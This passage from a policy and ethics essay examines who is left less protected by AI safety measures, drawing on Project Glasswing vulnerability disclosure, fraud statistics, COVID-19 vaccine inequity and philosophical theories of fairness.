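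As Cornelißen notes, none of this covers the software that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair for themselves. The total for that software may be much larger. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing helped uncover more than 100,000 flaws. Outsiders can follow only the flaws in open-source software from discovery to repair.

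### Where small organisations drop out

The steps between flaw and repair suit some users better than others. Let f be the chance that somebody finds a given flaw before an attacker does, r the chance that the maintainer then gets a usable report, m the chance that the maintainer repairs it, and u the chance that a user installs the repair in time. The chance that the whole process protects that user is

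P = f × r × m × u.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank and a clinic use the same program, for which f is 0.8, r is 0.9 and m is 0.5. If u is 0.95 for the bank and 0.3 for the clinic, the probability that the process protects them is 0.34 for the bank and 0.11 for the clinic. If the clinic also uses a billing program that a local firm wrote for a dozen customers, nobody may ever look for flaws in it, in which case f and P are both 0.

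Anthropic has tried to help smaller projects find vulnerabilities. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes its offer of regular free scans to open-source projects whose maintainers ask for them. A sole maintainer who has lost interest in a project is unlikely to ask, even if thousands of people still run its code.

Reports also take up their recipients' time. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, 34 of these were public by early November. The project had rejected 19 of the 34 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as real but minor, and not yet assessed the other nine. Curl is only one project, and its results look much worse than those from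 Anthropic's outside firms, which confirmed 94% of the possible flaws they reviewed as real. But the firms reviewed only about 17% of the possible flaws, and they count a bug as real even if the maintainer sees no reason to fix it.

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write fixes, according to an Anthropic statement quoted on longform.social. Checking flaws more carefully before reporting them may help. Cornelißen runs a scheme that verifies every flaw first, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported. The scheme covers only 15 projects, so it may not work at Anthropic's scale.

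Installing the patch is the last step and the hardest to observe. Anthropic warns on its dashboard that a released patch may not be widely installed. A large company has staff who install updates, while a clinic may depend on an old scanner that its manufacturer no longer updates.

A patch can increase the danger for those who install it late. Once a maintainer publishes it, an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Axios describes a test in which Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. A patch that protects a bank within a day may leave a clinic that takes longer to install it more exposed than it was when nobody knew about the flaw.

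### When guarding one target endangers another

Defences can also change whom attackers choose. Economists developed the basic argument in work on burglary and car theft, where the effect depends on whether the thief can see the protection.

Suppose a gang can make five attacks a year and has ten similar clinics to choose from. A successful attack brings in $40,000, and every attempt costs the gang $25,000. If no clinic has defences, the gang picks at random, so each clinic has a one in two chance of being attacked that year. Five clinics then buy a defence that always works.

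If the gang can see which clinics have the tool, it attacks the other five. Their chance of being attacked rises from one half to certainty, and the total number of attacks stays the same. If the gang can't tell the clinics apart, half its attempts fail and its average takings drop to $20,000 per attempt. That is less than an attempt costs, so the gang gives up, and the five clinics without the tool become as safe as the five that bought it.

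The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this difference in a 1991 article on precautions against theft. People may spend too much on visible protection, because it works partly by diverting thieves to their neighbours. They tend to spend too little on hidden protection, because their neighbours get much of the benefit without paying for it.

Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt tested the second half of the argument in a 1998 study of Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police trace a stolen car. Thieves can't tell from the outside which cars have one, whereas a steering-wheel lock may just send them to the next car. Car theft fell sharply where Lojack became available, and other crimes did not rise appreciably. The owners who paid for the device received less than a tenth of the total benefit.

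Computer defences can be of either kind. Attackers can often scan the internet for machines that run outdated software, so an installed update is visible to them, like the steering-wheel lock. A program that monitors a network for intruders is closer to Lojack. If it helps the police arrest the attackers, it protects everyone they would have attacked next.

AI could change both results. If it cuts the cost of an attempt in the example from $25,000 to $1,000, the gang will attack even if half its attempts fail, and hidden defences no longer deter it. But if AI also lets the gang attack all ten clinics, visible defences no longer divert attacks to undefended clinics, because the gang would have attacked those anyway. Displacement is therefore most likely when attackers have to choose between targets, for example because each attack needs skilled people to negotiate a ransom. It matters less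 for automated mass attacks.

Among related fields, payment fraud provides the clearest evidence of displacement. When British banks put chips into payment cards in the mid-2000s, fraud with stolen cards in shops fell, but fraud rose over the telephone and internet, and with copied cards in countries whose machines did not read the chip. Some of the rise came from the growth of online shopping rather than displacement. To measure displacement from Glasswing, researchers would need attack rates for members and comparable outsiders before and after April 2026. Those rates cannot be worked out from the dashboard, which gives numbers of flaws and repairs.

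### The case for restriction and the case against

The argument for restricting access is that it gave defenders time to repair flaws before attackers had similar tools, which left even people outside the programme better off than an immediate release to everyone would have. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and thought they might release them without safeguards. An immediate release would have helped small organisations too, but criminals could have started using the model at once, and the clinic would probably have been slower to do so.

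The value of the delay depends on how defenders used it. When Anthropic (2026) launched a wider support effort in October, it admitted that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" and named severe shortages of resources among open-source maintainers and infrastructure operators. Garrity adds that attackers have exploited only 2 of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. He reads this as a sign that the flaws are of little use to criminals, but it could also mean that defenders fixed them in time.

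Critics object more to who controls the delay than to the delay itself. The entrepreneur Pravin Kaushal argues in The Wire, an Indian news site, that safeguards cannot reliably distinguish defenders from attackers, so they send legitimate security work to a weaker model. "Attackers face no classifier at all", he writes. That is true of attackers who use an open-weight model, but those who use Claude do face one. He cites a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which defended itself with an open model. He does not want an Indian organisation's defence to depend on whether a foreign company's filter classifies it as an attack.

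The October rules answer part of this complaint, since Indian companies and individual researchers can now apply, but their access would still depend on Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic can withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and the June order showed that Washington can cut off customers in every country within a day. Anthropic also has not presented the programme as neutral between states. Its April announcement called it essential for "the US and its allies" to keep a decisive lead in AI. A hospital in a country that is not a US ally has reason to wonder how long its access would last.

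Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes middle powers as anxious about their cybersecurity and argues that they are stronger when they work together. Anthropic seems to have doubted that one company should run such a programme for long, suggesting in April that an independent body with public- and private-sector members might be the ideal home for the work in the medium term. In November, Anthropic still decided who could use Mythos, and the US government took part in reviews for the highest level of access.

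## Who bears the harm that safety measures leave behind?

How much harm a gap in protection causes a group depends on the group's exposure (the chance that a danger reaches its members), their susceptibility (how badly the danger hurts them), and their capacity to recover. For example, attackers may never try a hospital that lacks the best defensive tools, and a hospital they do break into may recover within a day.

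### Equal exposure, unequal loss

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI-written scam messages reach 20% of the people in each of two groups. In group A, 5% of those who get a message pay the scammer, and in group B, 15% do. Each victim loses $1,000. Victims in A later get back 80% of the money, mostly through their banks, while those in B get back only 20%. The average lasting loss per member of a group is

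L = E × S × D × (1 − R),

where E is the share of people the scam reaches, S the share of those who pay, D the amount each victim loses and R the share of it that victims recover. For A, this gives 0.2 × 0.05 × $1,000 × 0.2 = $2. For B, it gives 0.2 × 0.15 × $1,000 × 0.8 = $24, or twelve times as much, although the scam reached both groups equally.

If a developer's safeguard halved the number of messages, the losses would fall to $1 for A and $12 for B. B would save much more than A but would still lose twelve times as much.

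The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) is the first edition to count complaints involving AI separately, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*. The report covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center and records more than $20 billion in losses. Victims mentioned AI in 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. The true share is probably higher, since many victims cannot tell whether a scammer used AI.

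The figures by age cover all internet crime. HousingWire reports that Americans aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints in 2025 and lost $7.75 billion, 59% more than the year before. AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans, puts the losses of people in their 30s and 40s at $4.6 billion. People aged 60 and over filed about a fifth of all complaints but suffered 37% of the losses. They make up roughly a quarter of the population, so they don't seem to complain unusually often. But those who complained lost $38,500 each on average, compared with about $21,000 for all complainants.

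Older people often have more savings to steal, so these totals are a poor measure of hardship. A retired teacher may have no way to earn back $38,500. A young worker who loses $500 may be unable to pay the rent, yet her loss hardly affects the total. Figures by age also leave out income, which probably matters a great deal to how well victims recover.

### What 272 experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks that AI could pose between late 2025 and late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may revise their own ratings. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number rating each risk ranged from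 34 to 163.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The levels covered ten areas of harm, including privacy and democratic norms. The table gives the two areas that are easiest to measure.

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
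| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe from each of 24 AI risks in two scenarios. If governments and organisations added no new measures against AI risks, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24. If governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", five risks remained above 10% and none fell below 5%. The five were dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and the centralisation of power (11%).

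These percentages need careful interpretation because a $100 billion loss counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. Such a loss is much easier to imagine within five years than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. They also acknowledge that people worried about AI may be more likely to join such a panel. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though for much larger disasters, such as one that kills 800 million people.

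Like California's threshold, the scale does not depend on the share of a community that dies. A virus that killed all of Bhutan's roughly 800,000 people and nobody else would be rated "severe" for physical harm, the same level as an accident that killed 100.

The experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven kinds of actor were to each risk. For nearly every risk, the median rating was 4 or 5 for users of AI and for "affected stakeholders", such as employees and members of the public affected by AI decisions. Developers mostly got 3 or 4, and companies that supply computing power and data usually got 2. The order was almost reversed for responsibility, with developers of general-purpose models, governments, regulators and standards bodies rated 4 or 5 and affected people 2 or 3. The people best placed to prevent the harm would therefore suffer less of it, which weakens their reason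 to act. Saeri and colleagues point out that the same is true of aviation and medicines, where binding standards and liability help make up for it.

Saeri and colleagues also had the experts rate 14 sectors of the economy, but not countries or income groups, so a banker in Zurich and a farmer in Malawi are both "affected stakeholders". The study is good evidence that experts think the public is more vulnerable than developers, but it doesn't show which members of the public are most vulnerable or whose risk the pragmatic efforts would lower. The published averages could be the same whether severity fell everywhere or only in rich countries. Some of the 24 risks concern inequality directly, including discrimination and AI that works worse for some groups, but the study doesn't show who would suffer most from the others, such as a biological attack.

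The study's definition of vulnerability may make poor places look safer than they are. Saeri and colleagues defined exposure as contact with AI systems or dependence on them, and sectors that use little AI, such as agriculture, got low ratings. A village without computers has almost no exposure by this definition, yet an engineered virus could still reach it. The definition also omits how well an actor could recover, though it includes how badly the actor would be hurt.

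Asking this panel about poor countries might not have helped much. Of the 211 experts whose region is known, 167 came from North America or Europe, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. One expert did warn, in a written comment on toxic content, of "severe, localized impacts in some jurisdictions with weaker institutions" even with new safety measures in place, but the rating scales gave experts no way to record differences between jurisdictions.

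### Who died of COVID-19

Past disasters offer firmer evidence on who suffers when prevention fails. Pandemics are especially relevant because developers of frontier models worry that AI could help someone start one. Prevention at the source protects everyone, but once an outbreak begins, people depend on vaccines and hospital care. A dose or bed that one patient uses is unavailable to others, and whoever controls the supply can withhold it.

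*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates that vaccines averted 19.8 million deaths between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021 in 185 countries and territories, not including China. That is 63% of the 31.4 million deaths estimated to have occurred without vaccines. Watson and colleagues fitted a model of the epidemic to each country's excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, and then ran the model again without vaccines.

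| Country income | Fully vaccinated | Excess deaths since the start of the pandemic | Excess deaths per 10,000 people | Deaths averted by vaccines per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 68.8% | 2.5 million | 21 | 66 |
| Upper-middle | 50.1% | 4.7 million | 41 | 37 |
| Lower-middle | 29.8% | 9.7 million | 29 | 22 |
| Low | 3.6% | 1.1 million | 16 | 2.7 |

(The excess death rates follow from the study's totals and the population sizes its other figures imply.)

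Per person, vaccines averted about 24 times as many deaths in high-income countries as in low-income ones. Most of this gap came from supply, since rich countries gave about 14 times as many doses per person. Each dose also averted 1.8 times as many deaths there, partly because rich countries had more of the most effective vaccines. Watson and colleagues' model probably exaggerates the gap, because they assumed that the virus would have spread just as freely without vaccines. Many rich countries lifted restrictions only because they had vaccinated so many people.

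Low-income countries had the lowest rate of excess deaths despite having hardly any vaccines. The main reason is probably that their populations are young. *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates* (Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues, 2020) used age, sex and existing illnesses to predict the share of infected people who would die, which ranged from 0.11% in western sub-Saharan Africa to 1.07% in the rich countries of Asia and the Pacific. The figures for poorer regions are minimums, because they assume care as good as in countries with advanced hospitals.

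Rickards and Kilpatrick (2023), in *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates*, estimated that in New York in spring 2020 the virus killed 0.06% of infected people aged 18 to 45 and 4.7% of those over 75. They also compared the city with places such as England, Mexico and Brazil, and found that the death rate among infected people of the same age varied with income and income inequality.

*Variability in excess deaths across countries with different vulnerability during 2020-2023* (2023) reports a similar divide between countries. It covers 34 countries with detailed death records and adjusts for changes in population age. Excess deaths were very high in the 17 countries that were poorer or more unequal, while deaths in the other 17 in 2020–2023 were about the same as before the pandemic. This is a correlation, and countries with such detailed records are seldom among the world's poorest.

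Poor records also hide deaths. When Watson and colleagues fitted their model to official COVID-19 deaths instead of excess deaths, their estimate of the toll in low-income countries fell from 1.1 million to about 37,000. In high-income countries, it fell only from 2.5 million to 2.0 million. Judging protection by official deaths would therefore have missed most of the harm in the countries with the fewest vaccines. The excess deaths are uncertain too, since for many poor countries they come from another model. The problem extends beyond the pandemic. The World Health Organization's *World Health Statistics 2026* reports that only about a fifth of the world's deaths in 2023 had a usable record of their cause, and that nearly a third of countries have never reported causes of death to the WHO.

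### What fairer distribution would have changed

COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to vaccinate 20% of people in poorer countries by the end of 2021. WHO's target was 40% in every country. Watson and colleagues estimated that meeting the COVAX target would have averted another 156,900 deaths, and meeting WHO's target another 599,300. Meeting WHO's target would have raised the number of lives saved worldwide by only 3%, but it would have more than doubled the number in low-income countries, from about 180,000 to 380,000.

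These estimates assume that extra doses were available. Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, kept the total supply the same and divided it differently among 152 countries. If countries had shared vaccines fully from the start, 1.3 million fewer people would have died by the end of 2021. Deaths would have fallen by 39% in low-income countries but risen by 22% in high-income ones. Vaccinating the world's oldest people first would have reduced these changes to a 30% fall and a 16% rise. If rich countries had waited to share until they had offered vaccines to everyone over 40 at home, most of the benefit would have disappeared.

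Rich countries could have limited their own losses by lifting restrictions more slowly. In that version of the model, deaths worldwide fell from 133 to 84 per 100,000 people, partly because dangerous variants were less likely to emerge with fewer infections. That result depends heavily on how Moore and colleagues modelled variants and on how people would have behaved, which they call highly speculative.

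*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2023) separates the effect of the number of doses from the effect of when they arrived in 20 low- and lower-middle-income countries. Vaccinating at the US rate would have averted 54% to 94% of deaths in the year to October 2021, depending on the country. Starting on the same day as the United States, only one to four months earlier than they did, would have averted 6% to 50% even with no extra doses.

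Without the extra vaccines, these countries would have had to reduce the spread of the virus by a further 15% to 70% for four months to save as many lives. Much of that reduction would have had to come from stricter distancing. Moore and colleagues note that poor countries cannot sustain such restrictions because they lack the welfare systems to support people who stay at home.

In all three studies' simulations, more vaccines, or earlier ones, saved many lives in poorer countries, though in practice vaccine refusal and poor transport would have reduced the gains.

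### Where an engineered outbreak would differ

COVID-19 mostly killed old people, which favoured countries with young populations. An engineered virus that killed children or young adults would take away that advantage, and poor countries could then have the highest death rates as well as the fewest vaccines.

An attacker could also choose where to begin, release a pathogen in several cities at once, or design it to resist existing vaccines. If no vaccine worked, unequal access to vaccines would matter less, and the ability to stay at home or get hospital care would matter more. Jones (2023), in *Beyond ‘Error and Terror’*, recalls the philosopher Nick Bostrom's fear of a "doomsday virus" that spreads for a long time before it makes people ill and then kills most of them. Wealth would give little protection against this, because the virus could spread everywhere before anyone noticed it.

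Some biological weapons, such as anthrax, hardly spread from person to person. The victims of such an attack would be the people the attacker chose, who might well live in a rich capital city. The COVID-19 figures are therefore better evidence of how countries share scarce vaccines than of who would die in an attack.

### Natalie Jones on global injustice

Research on global catastrophes has concentrated on what Jones calls "error and terror", the accidents and attacks through which a few people could harm the whole world. Jones argues that this research should also consider global injustice, because it influences both who causes a catastrophe and who suffers from it.

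Jones's main case is climate change. Between 1751 and 2017, the United States produced about 25% of all carbon dioxide emissions, and the European Union and Britain another 22%. Africa and South America produced about 3% each. Yet the countries most at risk are mostly poor ones that contributed little. Jones traces both facts to the same history, in which colonial powers took wealth from the countries they ruled and later economic rules preserved much of the inequality. By 2018, developing countries were spending an average of more than 10% of their revenue on debt repayments, which left less for protection. After a disaster, many have to borrow again to rebuild, so they become less able to recover each time.

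Measures against a catastrophe can also harm the poor. Reservoirs for hydroelectric power have forced people from their homes, and using crops for fuel has raised food prices. Jones therefore wants researchers to ask who is harmed by a safety measure as well as who benefits. She also has a practical concern that negotiations over newer risks could repeat what happened in climate negotiations, where rich countries played down their responsibility, which damaged trust and delayed action by everyone.

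It is unclear how far this applies to AI, and Jones calls for research on AI and biological risks. The pandemic supports her view of who the victims are, at least where survival depended on scarce vaccines. Her view of the causes is harder to apply to AI. Burning fuel warms the climate, so researchers can work out each country's share. But an engineered pandemic might begin with a handful of people in any country, whose motives might have little to do with global inequality. Jones accepts that technical safeguards against such people will always be necessary.

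The parallel with climate change is closer for the companies that build the most advanced models. They are concentrated in a few countries, mainly the United States and China, while a serious failure could harm people anywhere. But people in poorer countries also benefit from AI. To show that AI follows the same pattern as climate change, researchers would need to compare each country's benefits from AI with the risks it faces.

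## Is unequal protection unjust if everyone is safer than before?

Jones regards the unequal burden of global catastrophes as an injustice. But people who agree on who bears the most harm can still disagree about whether a gap in protection wrongs anyone. The two-group example helps separate their reasons. Safety measures cut the yearly rate of serious harm in group A, 90% of the population, from 100 to 20 per 100,000 people. In group B, the rate (i) falls from 100 to 60, (ii) stays at 100 or (iii) rises to 120. Everyone is safer than before only in case (i).

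Utilitarians aim for the greatest sum of benefits, whoever receives them. They would welcome all three outcomes but prefer case (i), because its overall rate is the lowest. Their main argument is that everyone counts equally. Even in case (iii), the harms prevented in A far outnumber those added in B, and a planner who allowed the harms in A to avoid those in B would seem to value people in A less.

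Utilitarians also have reasons to help B. Parfit (1995) points out in *Equality or Priority?* that badly off people are often easier to help, and that the same resources usually do them more good. A utilitarian would also count suffering rather than incidents, so a fraud that took a pensioner's last savings would weigh more than one that a bank refunded.

Critics object that utilitarians ignore who benefits and so, if the harms are equally bad, prefer case (iii) to a programme that lowers both groups' rates to 31. The utilitarian can reply that the more equal programme would mean ten more serious harms a year per million people, and that each of those victims has as much at stake as anyone in B.

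### Everyone gains, but unequally

Parfit calls people telic egalitarians if they think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. Case (i) is awkward for them because A and B were equal before, so they must regard it as in one way worse than the start. Nearly all of them also care how well off people are, and would still call case (i) better overall.

Parfit's "levelling-down objection" goes further. Suppose A lost half of its new protection and its rate rose from 20 to 60, while B's stayed the same. In a population of a million, 360 more serious harms would occur each year, and nobody would gain. But the inequality would be gone, so a telic egalitarian has to say the change is better in one respect. A developer could do something similar by weakening its English safeguards until they were as bad as its Yoruba ones. Many people find it absurd to call that better in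 any respect. Replying that the change would be worse overall does not answer the objection, because, as Parfit (2012) argues, a moral theory can also be wrong about which facts make an outcome better.

The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts the implication but disputes the assumption behind the objection. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he calls this assumption "the Slogan". It holds that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for nobody. One of his counterexamples is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. Suppose a government's policy uses up a country's resources and also changes who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. A century later, people have hard lives that are still worth living. The policy is not worse for them, since without it they would never have existed, but it still seems to have made the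 future worse. Temkin also appeals to proportional justice, the idea that people should fare as well as they have behaved. If villains flourish while good people suffer, something is wrong even if nobody would gain from the villains' misfortune.

If the Slogan is false, undeserved inequality can be bad because it is unfair, even when removing it helps nobody. Temkin's argument weakens the levelling-down objection but doesn't prove that equality matters. Someone could reject the Slogan because of the non-identity problem and still see nothing good in exposing A to more attacks.

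Other egalitarians, whom Parfit calls deontic, object to inequality only when it is unjust, which depends on how it came about. They can hold that B has a claim to be raised to A's level without wanting A lowered to B's. They don't object if nobody could have protected B better, but with AI safeguards, somebody often could have. Neuwinger and colleagues used extra training to reduce unsafe answers across dozens of languages, so a developer that leaves some languages less protected has usually chosen to, even if it had reasons such as cost.

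However, many deontic views apply only within a community or among people who cooperate to produce a good. Parfit notes that people who hold such a view may favour less redistribution between countries than a utilitarian would. Under the narrowest of these views, a Yoruba speaker in Nigeria might have no claim on a company in California.

Parfit's alternative is the priority view, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He compares the worse off to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Likewise, B's members deserve priority because they are in danger, whatever A's rate is. Levelling down has no appeal on this view, because it makes some people worse off and benefits nobody.

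Parfit's priority view does not specify how much extra weight the worse off should get. If lowering either group's rate by a point cost the same, B would come first only if a harm to someone in B counted more than nine times as much as a harm to someone in A, because A is nine times as large. It is also unclear who is worse off. Parfit considers measuring this over whole lives. By that standard, a rich investor whom AI-assisted fraudsters often target may still be better off than a villager they never target. A prioritarian might then spend the money on the villager's clinic instead of on AI safety.

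Temkin objects that the priority view leaves out fairness, which depends on how people fare compared with one another. The view also allows enormous gains for the best-off as long as they do not come at the expense of the worse-off. In *Equality versus Priority* (2018; abstract on PhilArchive), Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argue that egalitarian views better respect both the unity of each person's life and the separateness of different people. A patient may reasonably accept a risk for her own likely gain, but imposing a loss on one person so that someone else can gain is harder to justify. A prioritarian can reply that B's remaining 60 harms were what troubled us about case (i), and that the comparison with A only drew attention to them.

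### One group gains nothing

In case (ii), A's rate falls by 80 points and nobody loses. Temkin says many economists would think it irrational to refuse such a change. Under the maximin rule, which ranks outcomes only by how well the worst-off group does, the change is neither better nor worse, because B's rate stays at 100.

Maximin comes from John Rawls's concern for the worst-off members of society. Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they did not know what place they would have in society. They might be in B, so they would want B to do as well as possible. But someone with a 90% chance of being in A would face an average rate of 24 in case (i), the same as the overall rate, so she could just as well choose to minimise the total. Rawls replied that people in this position would not know the odds and would have too much at stake to gamble, because the choice would affect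 their whole lives.

The greatest difficulty with maximin is that it can favour preventing a few harms in the worse-off group over preventing many more in the other. If a programme lowered both groups' rates to 58, anyone who follows maximin would have to prefer it to case (i), where B's rate is 60. In a population of a million, the programme would mean 2 fewer harms a year in B than in case (i), but 342 more in A. Rawls's defenders can answer that he meant his principle for a society's basic institutions and people's prospects over their whole lives, not for each safety measure. On that reading, the principle does not settle which safeguard to improve first, though an economy in which B's members are always the last to gain may still be unjust under it.

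A third approach, called sufficiency, guarantees everyone a minimum level of protection and allows gaps above it. Setting that minimum at no more than 70 harms per 100,000 people would allow case (i) and rule out case (ii). Crisp (2003) argues for a view of this kind in *Equality, priority, and compassion*. He objects that the priority view can favour small benefits for well-off people over substantial ones for people who are even better off. Crisp thinks the reason to put some people first is compassion, which no longer applies once they have enough.

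The choice of floor is hard to justify. With a floor of 50, case (i) would fail, and nothing in the example makes 70 a better choice. A planner who tried only to reduce the number of people below the floor might also help those just under it, who are the easiest to lift over, and leave the people in most danger where they are. Sufficientarians can avoid this by giving the most weight to those furthest below the floor, but they then need the same kind of weights as prioritarians.

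The philosopher John Broome defines a claim as a duty owed to a particular person, and holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. *How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2024) gives the example of a man who owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40. Paying them 10 and 30 would be fair. On Broome's account, paying them 5 and 15, or even nothing, would be just as fair, as Christian Piller discusses in *Treating Broome Fairly*.

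If members of A and B have equally strong claims to protection, all three outcomes are unfair, and the starting point, where everyone faced the same danger, was perfectly fair. Broome does not conclude that the start was better, because he thinks the greater good can override fairness. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), he holds that tossing a coin to decide between saving five people and saving one would be fair, but that one should save the five anyway. Wintein and Heilmann prefer to build this concern into fairness itself, by first satisfying what people are owed outright as far as possible and only then looking at proportions.

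So whether B has a complaint in case (ii) depends on what its members are owed. A customer who pays for a chatbot in Swahili has a good claim to safeguards that work in Swahili. A clinic that has never dealt with Anthropic has a weaker claim to a place in Project Glasswing, unless anyone who can easily protect others owes them that protection.

### One group becomes less safe

Case (iii) differs because the safety measure itself puts B in more danger, as when a bank's new defences send attackers to a clinic. Even a prioritarian might accept the measure, because it prevents 36 harms in A for each one it adds in B. A harm in B would have to count more than 36 times as much as a harm in A to make the change bad.

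Contractualists object to this kind of adding up. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an action is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare individuals' complaints one at a time, so many small complaints cannot combine to outweigh a large one. They would save one person from death rather than spare any number of others a headache.

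The ban on adding up people's complaints can lead to strange results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of Parfit's in which everyone will die at 30. A doctor can give one woman 40 more years, or give her and a million others 5 more years each. The woman has the largest complaint, so the doctor would give her the 40 years and the others nothing. Some contractualists accept such results, and others adjust how they measure complaints.

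Risk also makes the question harder because nobody knows in advance who will be harmed. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) considers a million children who will die of a virus unless they receive one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Result | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | 0 |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed | About 1,000, and nobody can predict whose |
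| 3 | All survive unharmed except children with a certain genotype | 1,000, known in advance |

Ex post contractualists judge the complaints people will have once the outcome is known. They choose vaccine 1 because some child will almost certainly die with vaccine 2 or 3. Ex ante contractualists, such as Frick, judge complaints by each person's prospects beforehand. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) illustrates Frick's reasoning with a child called Ann. If a healthy life is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, vaccine 1 has an expected value of 8 for her and vaccine 2 has one of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. Frick therefore ranks vaccine 2 first, vaccine 1 second and vaccine 3 last.

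Vaccines 2 and 3 have the same average failure rate. A safeguard that fails at random for one user in a thousand resembles vaccine 2, and one that fails only for speakers of a particular language resembles vaccine 3. On Frick's view, the second kind is much harder to justify, because the developer can't tell those speakers that it did what was best for them.

Rüger objects that Frick's view makes too much depend on ignorance. Suppose doctors tested the children's genes but lost the results before anyone read them. Each child would again seem to have a 99.9% chance of surviving with vaccine 3, so Frick's reasoning would make the vaccine acceptable, although the same children would die. By the same logic, a developer could make an unequal safeguard easier to justify by never testing it in Yoruba.

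Frick has a partial answer. He considers a very expensive test that would identify the doomed children, and defends giving the vaccine without the test because there are justifiable limits on what anyone must spend to find out. That defence does not cover a developer who could have found out cheaply. Lee and colleagues compared many models across languages, so a large company could hardly claim that it can't afford such tests.

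In case (iii), the conflict between A and B exists from the start. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) discusses a similar example about Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Ten million people like him each face a one-in-a-million chance of severe injury from falling debris, so about ten of them will probably be hurt. Ex ante contractualists would usually permit flying because each person's risk is tiny, but ex post contractualists have trouble permitting it because Jeb loses an arm, while without flights the passengers would have lost only a convenience.

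A strict comparison of complaints makes case (iii) easier to justify than one might expect. The measure raises each B member's risk of serious harm by 20 in 100,000, but without it each A member's risk would be 80 in 100,000 higher. An ex ante contractualist could therefore accept the measure. Ex post, someone in A will suffer a serious harm without the measure and someone in B will suffer one because of it, so their complaints may be equally strong. Some contractualists break such a tie in favor of the side with more complaints.

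At this point, the verdict is close to the utilitarian one. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that this happens often. She argues that many contractualist principles are in effect ways of adding up harms and benefits across people, and that the rest would rule out all ordinary activities, since almost everything people do carries some risk for others. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, writes that developing a specific moral theory from the idea of justifiability to others may well have been a mistake, though he still finds the idea appealing.

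Even so, case (iii) is harder to defend than case (i). A developer can tell a member of B in case (i) that its measure made her safer, but in case (iii) it can tell her only that others gained more than she lost. Many people also think it is worse to endanger someone than to fail to protect someone, which would give her loss of 20 points more weight than A's gain of 80.

Whether case (iii) is unjust also depends on the alternatives. Each member of B faces a risk 89 in 100,000 higher under case (iii) than under a programme that lowered both groups' rates to 31, while each member of A faces a risk only 11 in 100,000 lower. If the two programmes cost about the same, contractualists would reject case (iii).

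Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, has proposed that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, but most pedestrians also benefit from a society with cars. Defenders of air travel can similarly argue that Jeb gains from living in a society where everyone is free to pursue their own way of life. On Hansson's principle, a measure that put B in more danger could be acceptable if B's members gained from other measures, but not if the same people lost every time.

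BMJ's *Covid-19 and the ethics of risk* (2020) offers more practical conditions. The benefits must outweigh the disadvantages, the people at risk should be volunteers or receive fair extra pay where possible, anyone harmed should get compensation, and whoever imposes the risk should take special care to reduce it. Members of B have not volunteered, so the case for imposing the risk on them depends mainly on compensation and care.

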